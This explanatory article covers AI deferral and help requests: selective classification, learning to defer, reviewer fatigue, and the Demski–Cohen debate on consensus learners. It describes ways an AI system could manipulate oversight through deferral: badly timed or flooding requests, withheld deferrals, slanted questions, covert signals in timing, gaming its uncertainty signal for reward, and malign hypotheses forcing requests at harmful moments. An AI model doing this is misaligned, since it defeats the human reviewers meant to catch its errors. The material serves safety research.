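# Deferral and help requests as a way for AI systems to manipulate or cause harm

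## What it means for a model to abstain, defer or ask for help

In machine learning, deferral means that a system handles some cases itself and leaves the rest to a person or another system. Engineers use it as a safety measure. As early as 1957, Chow had worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. In most current designs, the system picks which cases to pass on. This gives the system, or whoever shapes its confidence, some control over when people get involved and what they see, and that control can do harm as well as good.

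Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. When a car's driving software meets a confusing situation on the road, it can ask a human assistant for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 assistants are on duty at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Waymo says the assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", as quoted in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

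Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a letter, summarised in Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, that its remote assistants advise only when the driving system requests help and do not passively watch live feeds. The car can reject their suggestions, and the system resolves most of its requests itself before a human responds. One US team has a narrow form of control, a tool that could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven operators about remote assistance, also describes the driving system as responsible for driving.

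Waymo's software decides when to request help, often resolves the situation before anyone replies, and doesn't have to follow the advice. A human assistant who isn't watching can't know about a situation if the car never sends a request, though none of this suggests that Waymo's cars are bad at requesting help.

### Who acts next, and how soon

A help request, such as the one a Waymo car sends, is a question that an acting system sends to a human before continuing. The system keeps control throughout.

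A model abstains when it gives no answer on a case. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), represents abstention as a special output symbol that replaces the prediction whenever an uncertainty score passes a threshold. Abstaining does not pass the case to anyone in particular, so what happens next depends on the system around the model, which may include a human reviewer, a further test or no follow-up. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), for instance, deals with ranking and recommendation systems, where abstaining often means falling back on a default ranking with no human involved.

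In a deferral, the model passes the case or the decision to a human or another system, and the recipient acts next. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) uses online forum moderation to show how this differs from plain abstention. A moderation model with a reject option might abstain on sarcastic messages because it tends to get them wrong. A model that has learned to defer also takes into account how well the human moderators do. It passes a message to a moderator when the moderator is likely to be right and the model is likely to be wrong.

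The time available to the person varies far more than these definitions suggest. A moderator can leave a doubtful message for an hour, and a loan officer can leave an application for a day. Someone who must take over a moving car has only seconds, and needs some of them to work out what is happening. A handoff is the transfer of control from machine to human, including the time the human needs to get ready. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats switching a system off as a special case of a handoff. If software that steers a car or an aircraft simply stops sending commands, people may die, so a good shutdown procedure leaves a human or another system safely in charge. The paper also quotes a 1960 remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about people and machines that work much faster than they do: "the two do not gear together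 without serious difficulties".

The timing of a help request also matters, especially when it comes from an agent, a program built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of how such agents estimate their own reliability, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that an irreversible step can rule out every good way of continuing. A signal of doubt is therefore useful only if it comes while recovery is still possible. For example, an agent that is unsure whether to delete a database should ask before deleting it.

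Researchers define these terms differently, which makes published figures hard to compare. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, counts both explicit refusals and clarifying questions as abstention, but gives no credit to an agent that silently stops halfway. Its score therefore combines refusals with requests for clarification.

### Four measures, and what they miss

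Suppose a forum receives 1,000 messages, and its model judges 800 of them and passes 200 to moderators. The model's coverage, the share of cases it judges itself, is 80%, and its deferral rate is 20%. If it misjudges 24 of those 800 messages, its selective risk, the error rate on the cases it judges itself, is 3%. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 90% confidence on each of 100 messages and judges about 90 of them correctly, it is well calibrated at that confidence level. If it judges only 70 correctly, it is overconfident.

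Coverage, deferral rate and selective risk are aggregate measures, so very different choices about which messages to defer can produce nearly the same values. If the model on the same forum defers 20 messages it would have judged correctly and keeps 20 it should have deferred, coverage is still 80%. If it gets half of the newly kept messages wrong, its errors rise from 24 to 34 and its selective risk from 3% to 4.25%, but a week of harder messages might produce the same rise. The swap may matter a good deal to the 20 people whose messages now wait in a queue, or to the 10 affected by the extra errors.

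The totals also leave out the moderators' errors. If they misjudge 30 of their 200 messages, the forum makes 54 errors in 1,000, or 5.4%, although the model's selective risk is 3%. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether a business agent is fit for use, therefore sets its reliability requirement for the whole workflow, including human review and its cost, instead of optimising coverage alone.

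### What deferral is good for

Giving a model some say in when people step in is valuable because a model without that option has to act on a guess when it is uncertain. Rabanser gives three examples. A diagnostic model that cannot tell whether a tumour is benign can flag the scan for a radiologist. A credit model can leave borderline applications to an analyst, which lowers the risk of unjust refusals for people with unusual histories. A self-driving car in dense fog can slow down or stop.

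Deferral can measurably improve accuracy, though the gains are not always large. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested deferral on knowledge tracing, the task of predicting from a student's past answers whether the next one will be correct. When the models left the least certain 20% of predictions to a teacher, accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, with no retraining. The models abstained least often on the weakest quarter of students, at a rate of 16 to 17%. The accuracy figure covers only the predictions the models kept, so it does not measure how well a teacher would do on the others.

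A second reason is that human attention is limited. Punzi and colleagues write that people are usually the time bottleneck in joint decisions, so nobody can check every prediction. They also list well-documented failings among people who try to supervise a machine, from distrusting it too much after one visible mistake to approving everything. If a model marks its own doubtful cases, its overseers can see where their time is best spent. The alternatives are to check everything, which they rarely have time to do, or to sample at random, which spends most of their time on cases where nothing is wrong.

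AI agents already ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupted it. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. For experienced users who work this way, the agent's questions are a large part of the oversight that remains.

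Punzi and colleagues note that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much a reject option helps when humans take the rejected cases, and that whatever makes a case hard for the model may make it hard for the expert too. Deference can also go too far. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid and lets a single person decide to shut it down, causing many deaths. Still, these concerns are arguments for deferring well, and most of them assume that someone or something must choose which cases to defer.

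### Five ways to misuse it

Control over deferral could do harm in at least five ways:

- Asking at a bad moment: the system hands over when the person has too little time or attention left to decide well, or when the step that mattered is already past undoing.
- Asking too often: a flood of requests uses up the hours of the people who answer them, or trains those people to approve without reading.
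- Staying silent: the system keeps a case it should have passed on, and the overseer never learns that there was anything to decide.
- Asking a slanted question: the wording, the options on offer or the choice of facts pushes the person towards one answer.
- Sending a signal by the pattern of asking: someone who can see only when the system defers learns something about the cases, or reads a message that the timing encodes.

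The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. On wording, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022) reports experiments in which people looked for animals in wildlife-camera images that an AI system had deferred to them. The way the system announced its deferral significantly changed how accurate they were, but no one in the experiments chose the wording to mislead them.

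The choice of which cases to defer might have a similar effect, even with no accompanying message. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) hypothesizes that when nearly all deferred cases belong to one class, experts fall into shortcuts that fail on the exceptions. Deferrals could also reveal information. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that in a loan system "patterns of deferral could leak certain demographic information". Such a leak can occur without any intent to communicate, unlike a message deliberately encoded in the timing of deferrals.

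Silence is probably the hardest of the five to study because it leaves no request to examine. Someone has to review the cases the system kept and work out which ones it should have passed on.

### Where a bad deferral comes from

A moderator who opens a deferred message sees the message and perhaps a low confidence score. The score looks the same whether the cause was an honest error, an outsider who shaped the input, the organisation that runs the model, or a model with aims of its own. The evidence for these four causes differs greatly.

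Honest mistakes about when to abstain are common and well documented. Rabanser describes how confidence estimates become unreliable when the data in use drift away from the training data, so that a model abstains too often or answers when it should have abstained. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in which robotic agents went ahead despite physical and perceptual uncertainty, a "yes-man" pattern. They note that a model can produce a relevant warning signal that the part of the system that chooses actions then fails to use.

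Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, directly tested whether outsiders could disrupt agents by planting false compliance warnings in material the agents read during office-style tasks, while leaving the official records clean. Across 51 pairs of tasks and three models, the agents completed the clean version but failed the one with the warning in 10 to 28% of pairs. When the instructions told them to put caution first, this rose to 41 to 86%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate but still completed 96% of the clean tasks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness.

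An outside attacker may also want to cause the deferral itself. In *Forced Deferral* (2026), Liu, Zeng and colleagues altered the borders of images to lower a cheap model's confidence, so that it passed the query to a stronger model that costs the provider more. The query goes to another model, so the result applies to the deferral mechanism and not to human overseers. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) considers a worse variant, in which the attacker steers cases to an accomplice among the experts, who earns more by receiving more cases.

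The organisation that runs a model can manipulate when it abstains more easily than any outsider can, because it controls the training. Rabanser shows that an operator can lower a model's confidence on chosen kinds of input, or for chosen groups of people, while accuracy elsewhere stays high. The operator can then turn those people away and blame the model's uncertainty. This laboratory result shows that such artificial uncertainty is feasible, not that any company has used it.

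A model with aims of its own would time, word or withhold its requests to serve an end its developers had not intended. The evidence is thinnest for this case. Lin and colleagues come close to it when they write that rewarding timely abstention in training may create incentives to manipulate the uncertainty signal without fixing the underlying errors. A model could learn to do that without anything like a plan, simply because expressing doubt at the right moments earned reward. Arranging its questions around a hidden goal would go further, and the case for worrying about that rests mainly on argument.

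## How a deferral rule decides, and what its guarantees leave open

A deferral rule is the function that determines, case by case, whether a model acts or defers, so anyone who wants to influence when the model defers has to do it through this rule. Researchers have proved much about these rules, including which ones make the fewest errors, but most of the proofs concern averages over many cases and guarantee little about any single case.

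### A price on deferring

The oldest rule needs only the model's probability for its best answer and a penalty for deferring. Chow described the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and d for a deferral. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should defer whenever 1 − p is greater than d. With d = 0.1, the model defers at p = 0.85, where the expected penalty for answering is 0.15, and answers at p = 0.95, where it is 0.05.

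With two classes, the rule splits the probability scale into three parts. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2. The model answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and declines to answer in between. The model gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96, but a tiny change near 0.8 can change who decides, so someone who wants to force or prevent a deferral only has to move the probability across that threshold.

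Chow's rule is optimal when the class probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and deferrals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, as they are in practice, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The rule also assigns the same penalty to every deferral, whether the case goes to a specialist or to someone at the end of a long shift.

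### A threshold with a guarantee

The penalty for deferring is often hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages. Selective classification avoids this difficulty by setting a target instead. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), an engineer can fix the selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest selective risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the first problem in 2010, for the special case in which some rule makes no errors on the cases it keeps.

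Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained classifier, a confidence score and a sample of cases with known answers. Their algorithm sorts the sample by confidence, tries a threshold, counts the errors among the cases above it and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It then raises or lowers the threshold and repeats until the bound is just under the target.

The bound comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose the model keeps 1,000 sample cases and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were b, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − b)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives b = 0.69%, so an engineer who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of being misled can promise an error rate below 0.69%. With only 100 kept cases, the same clean run supports a promise of just 6.7%. (The algorithm's own bounds are slightly looser, because it tries several thresholds.)

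In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered every time. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

This guarantee bounds the average error on the cases the model keeps, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. It assumes almost nothing about the confidence score, so a bad score lowers coverage but doesn't break the bound. The bound would therefore still hold if an operator had first lowered the scores of a chosen group, as in the artificial uncertainty that Rabanser demonstrated.

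*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that penalizing deferrals, fixing the risk and fixing the coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, which estimates the expected error on each case, keeps the cases below a threshold and defers those above it. When the coverage is fixed, the optimal rule has to keep a certain number of the cases exactly at the threshold, but any selection of that size is equally good. Franc and colleagues select these cases at random, though the theorem doesn't require it.

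### When the average improves and a group does worse

Abstention can also harm particular people without anyone tampering with it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective classification on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays in which models were known to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

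On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more. Accuracy on the worst group, the one where the models were least accurate, rose much less and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of the cases they were most confident about raised the models' accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. On CelebA, a test of identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

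Abstaining removes the low-confidence cases, so it helps only if errors are concentrated there. It can lower accuracy for a group if the model makes many of its mistakes confidently. For example, if the model is right about 60 of 100 people, and its 40 least confident answers include 30 right and 10 wrong, removing those answers leaves 30 right and 30 wrong, and accuracy drops from 60% to 50%.

To check that the gaps weren't simply a result of answering fewer cases, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but abstained without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst-performing group. A training method that evens out accuracy across groups before any abstention largely fixed the problem, but it requires a group label for each training example.

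These figures cover only the cases the models kept. A good human reviewer could make up some of the difference on the cases the models passed on, but couldn't correct the confident mistakes, because the models never pass those on. For the patients with fluid and no tube, the harm comes from withheld deferrals, which are cases the models should have passed on but didn't.

### Adding the human to the rule

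The rules so far have used only the model's chance of error. Learning to defer, as in the forum moderation example, also uses the human's chance of error. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced this approach in *Predict Responsibly*. They point out that if a doctor is even worse than the model at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

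Their training objective counts the model's error when the model answers and the human's error when it defers. Madras and colleagues proved that this reduces to Chow's setting, with a fixed penalty for deferring, if the human's expected error is the same on every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the best possible rule for this objective is to defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also allows a penalty for using the human's time, in which case the system defers only when the human's advantage exceeds that penalty.

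It is hard to train a model on this objective directly, because a small change in the model's settings usually changes no decisions at all and gives the training process nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth loss. They treat "defer" as one more class, so the network divides a total share of 1 between the ordinary classes and deferral. For each training case the loss is

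−log(share of the correct class) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the shares settle at p/(1 + h) for a class with probability p and h/(1 + h) for deferral, where h is the human's chance of being right. If the most likely class has p = 0.8 and h is 0.95, the shares are 0.41 for that class and 0.49 for deferral, so the model defers. If h is 0.7 instead, they are 0.47 and 0.41, so it answers. Because all the shares have the same denominator, choosing the largest one always matches the best rule.

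Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, in which the human makes no errors on the larger group. A simple classifier should then learn the smaller group and ignore the larger. This lowers the total error, but the model does poorly on the cases it defers, so it has no good answer for them if the human is absent or overworked.

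Real systems may also be far from the best rule. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied classifiers and deferral rules that are both linear, meaning that each splits the cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They assumed that some such pair makes no errors. Finding a perfect linear classifier is easy without deferral, but with deferral no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP. That equality would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems generally thought to be hard.

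The proof uses a human who always answers "no". Suppose the right answer is "yes" only for cases on the correct side of two lines. The classifier can use one line, and the deferral rule can use the other, sending every case on its wrong side to the human. An efficient method for learning to defer would therefore also find the two lines, a problem already known to be hard.

This result describes the worst case, and people can still build useful systems. Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method for problems of moderate size and a new smooth loss that performs well on larger ones. But a system can still defer the wrong cases because training didn't find the best rule, so a few bad deferrals are weak evidence that someone arranged them.

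### Asking for information instead of a decision

In learning to defer, either the model or the human decides each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy this can lose. In its example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is right. The model has one fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the physician has the other from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the answer to two options and then has to guess, so the system is right half the time however it divides the cases between them. If the model instead requests the physician's fact and combines it with its own, it is right every time.

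Pugnana and colleagues also work out which cases the model should ask about when the human can answer only a limited share of requests. The model should estimate how much the human's information would reduce its expected loss on each case, and ask where the reduction is largest. It has to estimate this because the information arrives only after the request. If the model underestimates the value of asking about some kind of case, it never collects the answers that would correct the estimate.

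*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and the extra information that expert receives. The best rule compares the expected cost of every combination, but a seemingly natural way of training it can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the first expert costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way, so the system should choose the first expert and skip the information. A training loss that multiplies the two choices together scores the experts at 0.60 and 0.40, where lower is better, and so picks the second. The 0.90 option counts against the first expert even though the best rule would never use it, and more data would not correct this error.

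A rule of this kind also lets the system influence what the expert knows when deciding, which matters if the system's aims differ from those of the people it works for.

### The same totals with twice the errors

Most of these results treat the human as fixed, meaning that the human may be better at some cases than others but doesn't get tired. Mozannar and colleagues model the human as "a fixed predictor", and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* does the same.

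Suppose a system handles 2,000 cases, half by day and half by night. The model gets 1,800 of them right. It is equally uncertain about the other 200, 100 from each period, and gets 80% of these right if it keeps them. The rule has to defer exactly 100 cases to reviewers, who are right 95% of the time by day and 70% by night.

If the system defers the 100 uncertain day cases, the reviewers make 5 errors and the model makes 20 on the uncertain night cases it keeps, for a total of 25. If it defers the night cases instead, the reviewers make 30 errors and the model makes 20 on the day cases, for a total of 50.

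| Uncertain cases deferred | Coverage | Model's errors | Selective risk | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by day | 95% | 20 in 1,900 | 1.05% | 5 | 25 |
| 100 by night | 95% | 20 in 1,900 | 1.05% | 30 | 50 |
| None | 100% | 40 in 2,000 | 2% | 0 | 40 |

The two ways of deferring have the same coverage and selective risk, but one produces twice as many errors. Deferring the night cases leads to more errors than never deferring, yet it halves the selective risk. Someone who judged the system by selective risk would think the reviewers had helped.

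Under Franc and colleagues' theorem, both choices are optimal because all 200 cases sit exactly at the threshold. The example doesn't depend on exact ties, which are rare when confidence scores are continuous. If the model's chance of error were 20.1% on the uncertain night cases and 20% on the uncertain day cases, the rule with the lowest selective risk would have to defer the night cases. Compared with deferring the day cases, this would lead to an expected 0.1 fewer errors by the model and 25 more by the reviewers.

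Learning to defer helps only if the system has the right information. If the engineers record only the reviewers' overall accuracy of 82.5%, deferring looks equally useful on all 200 cases. If they give the system the time of day and train it on reviews from both periods, it can learn to defer during the day and decide the night cases itself, so the gap isn't inherent in the theory.

The total error rate would also show the difference, at 1.25% against 2.5%, but only if someone later learns the right answers to the deferred cases. Even then, the extra errors would be on the reviewers' record, and a manager who saw that the night shift got 30% of its cases wrong might well blame the reviewers. The cause could be a system that deliberately timed its deferrals, or a batch of work that someone scheduled for midnight without thinking about it.

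### Reviewers who change

Human accuracy does vary over a day, though perhaps less than in the example. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If accuracy differed by the same 11 percentage points, every 100 cases deferred at the wrong time would result in 11 extra errors.

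Mou and colleagues show that when a human's accuracy changes over time, the best rule is still to defer if the human's chance of being right at that moment is at least as high as the model's. Their system learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually varies and adjusts that estimate using recent results. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance. In a separate test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated the daily decline in reviewers' accuracy to make the methods easier to compare, so those gains are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real hospital.

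Deferring cases can itself make a reviewer perform worse. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), each deferral adds one to the reviewer's workload count, and the simulated reviewer improves at first and then tires as the count rises. Each deferral therefore affects the quality of later reviews, so the system has to plan over the whole session. Zhang and colleagues trained it by trial and error, with limits on how often it could defer. It outperformed the existing methods they tested on four image datasets, most clearly when reviewers tired quickly. The simulation assumed that every case tired reviewers equally and that they didn't recover during a session.

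A system that can predict how its requests will affect a reviewer can use those predictions to protect the reviewer's accuracy. With a different objective, it could use them to wear the reviewer down, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

Some guarantees allow for changes in the experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that learns as it works, while experts come and go and their accuracy shifts. The system finds out only whether the answer it used was right, not what the other experts would have said. The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the system's total loss and that of the best single rule chosen with hindsight. Over T cases, expected regret grows no faster than T to the power of 2/3, so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on that average takes eight times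 as many cases.

That guarantee applies only to linear rules under several technical assumptions, and if the best single rule is poor, a system with low regret still makes many errors. The experts' accuracy may change in any pattern, but the pattern must be fixed before the system makes its random choices. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who tires because of the system's own deferrals, as in Zhang and colleagues' model.

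Mou and colleagues warn that a system adapting to its reviewer takes over more cases when it rates the reviewer as less reliable, which reduces oversight if the model itself is wrong. The system also learns how well the reviewer is doing only from the cases it defers, so if it rarely or never defers, it can't detect that a tired reviewer has recovered and should be sent more cases. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. Dang and colleagues' method already makes some of its choices at random, partly for this reason.

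## Learners that ask when unsure: the safety proofs and the objection about timing

A low average error rate is not enough when one mistake can be irreversible. Some researchers have therefore proved several stronger results, in which a learner that asks a human whenever it is unsure almost never causes a disaster the human would have avoided. The proofs assume, in one form or another, that asking is harmless, and the main objection is that a request at the wrong moment can cause harm.

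### Acting only on agreement

A consensus algorithm is a learner that acts only when its leading hypotheses agree. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) describes a simple version that keeps, say, its 100 most probable hypotheses about what to do. When they disagree, it asks for feedback, discards the hypotheses that turn out to be wrong and perhaps adds replacements.

The design guards against malign hypotheses, which are those that would produce catastrophic output. Such a hypothesis might predict perfectly for years and then give one harmful answer when doing so served its own aim. If at least one of the 100 is harmless and always right, no malign hypothesis can cause a harmful action, because the harmless one will give a different answer. The malign one can only match the others or break the consensus.

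Demski was responding to a learner that Michael Cohen had announced earlier that year in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the full account. The learner imitates a human in a world that never resets, so it has no separate practice period. It gives each hypothesis about the human a weight, which rises or falls with how well the hypothesis predicts the human's actions. It considers every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number set by the engineer.

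For each possible action, the learner then finds the lowest probability that any of these leading hypotheses gives it, and takes the action with that probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The learner uses whatever is left over to ask the human to act instead:

chance of asking = 1 − (sum over all actions of the lowest probability any leading hypothesis gives that action).

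Suppose a car has to brake or continue. Under hypothesis A, the human would brake with probability 0.90 and continue with probability 0.10. Under hypothesis B, these probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, but under hypothesis C they are 0.20 and 0.80.

| Leading hypotheses | Car brakes unaided | Car continues unaided | Car asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| A, B and C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

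C assigns continuing a probability of 80%, which raises the chance of a request from 2% to 70% but doesn't make the car any more likely to continue unaided. A single hypothesis can determine when the car asks for help, though not which action it takes, and it can stay on the list until then by making the same predictions as A.

C does have a little influence over the action. If the human brakes 90% of the time, as A predicts, the car continues in 10.2% of cases without C and in 17% with it. These figures include the cases that the car hands to the human, who continues in a tenth of them. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, no action can become more than twice as likely as it would be with the human in charge, and an action the human would never take still has zero probability.

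### What the theorems promise

Let w be the weight that the learner gives at the start to the true hypothesis about the human, and let θₜ be its chance of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that, with k possible actions,

expected value of (θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ k × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

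The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time steps, has a finite expected value. The probability of asking therefore falls towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking. This also means that the expected number of requests in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

Another theorem concerns harm. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the human acting the whole time, it stays unlikely when the learner takes over, as long as the true hypothesis remains on the list. The theorem holds only in what the paper calls a fair setting, where an action has the same effects whoever takes it and the human behaves the same way however often the learner has acted alone.

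Cohen and colleagues illustrate the learner with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the choices stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The theorem's bound is far looser. The example has about 530,000 hypotheses, 17 possible actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If every hypothesis starts with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The theorem shows that requests eventually become rare, but only the experiment suggests that this can happen soon.

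The theorems also assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and that an engineer can estimate w well enough to set α. Cohen and colleagues call these the main weaknesses of their results and admit that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

### The objection

Demski raises five problems with consensus algorithms. The one he regards as the deal-breaker is that a malign hypothesis still controls when the system asks. It could force a request when it predicts a poor answer from the human, or when the request itself would do damage. His example, which he calls silly, is a self-driving car that asks for feedback just as it needs to swerve to avoid a crash. He grants that nobody should put such a system in charge of decisions that urgent. But every request affects the world somehow, and a malign hypothesis only has to find a moment when those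 effects would lead to catastrophe.

The theorem about harm doesn't address this, because it assumes a fair setting, where requests have no effects of their own. Others had noticed this gap. In the discussion of Cohen's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a similar algorithm, explicitly assuming that replacing a safe action with a request can't make things unsafe, and added that people should question that assumption. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked whether it is safe to wait, or whether many well-behaved systems might all stop and ask at once.

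Demski argues that keeping the learner in a safe training period, with a human always on duty and nothing urgent to decide, until the malign hypotheses are exposed can't work, because nobody knows when the period should end. A short program can behave exactly like the right one for an enormous number of steps and then differ. For programs up to a given length, the best general bound on how long this can last is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. This is compatible with the theorem on requests, which limits the total number of requests but not when the last one comes.

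The busy beaver bound covers every possible program, but Demski's conclusion that a request might come at any time seems right even for far simpler learners, because a malign hypothesis doesn't need to count steps. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Evan Hubinger points out that a model with access to internet text could work out what year it is, or whether anyone has yet factored a famous large number, and wait for a sign that training is over.

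### Cohen's replies

Cohen's main reply to Demski is that the timing of a request makes no difference for a learner that imitates people, because the learner does whatever the person would do if they stepped in. If a person who took the wheel at the last second would crash, the harmless hypotheses also predict a crash, so the car crashes whether or not it asks for help. A malign hypothesis that forces a request at that moment therefore doesn't change the action taken.

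This is mathematically correct, but it does more to make the proof work than to keep passengers safe. The learner updates its weights only on steps where it asked for help, so it learns to copy a person who has just received control. If that person drives badly just after taking over, the learner will drive badly all the time.

Demski replied that a person using a good autopilot will eventually be distracted, perhaps sipping a drink, when it requests help. They may then crash in a situation they would have handled safely if they had been driving normally. Demski would concede the point if the human drove constantly and the system only chose which data to use, but then the autopilot wouldn't save the human any work.

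This rejoinder succeeds against Cohen's first reply. If a driver's skill depends on how long the machine has been in charge, the fairness condition fails and the theorem about harm no longer applies. The falling rate of requests, which counts as a success in the proof, may make the problem worse, since a driver who gets one request a year has more reason to stop watching than one who gets ten a day. Experiments are needed to measure how much attention drivers lose.

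Cohen proposes advance warning to deal with the problem of the inattentive driver. The system could look a few steps ahead, check whether any likely situation would make it ask for help, and if so alert a human, who would start driving in a simulator before receiving control. A small team could serve many cars this way, though there would be some false alarms. Cohen believes that a driver with five seconds to take in the scene would crash at about the usual rate, but he cites no data for this.

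Warning the human in advance would help with disagreements that the system can foresee. The system would have to forecast the road ahead, which an imitation learner doesn't otherwise need to do because it only predicts the human's actions. It would then check whether its hypotheses disagree on the forecast scenes. This would reveal an honest hypothesis's disagreement, but a malign hypothesis could agree on the forecast and disagree on the real road if it could tell them apart. Demski doubted that the procedure was airtight. Cohen replied that he had offered it only to show that the human needn't drive forever, which it does show.

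Cohen also argues that a malign hypothesis gets only one chance, because the learner discards it as soon as it errs. That is true of a hypothesis that gives the human's actual choice a probability of zero. C in the braking example would last longer. Each time the human brakes in answer to a request, C's weight relative to A's falls by a factor of 4.5 (0.90 divided by 0.20). If all three hypotheses start with equal weight and the human always brakes, C drops off the list after three requests when α is 0.01. With the α of 10⁻¹⁴ from the travel-agent example, it takes 22. C could spread those 22 requests over any length of time by making the same predictions as the others in between.

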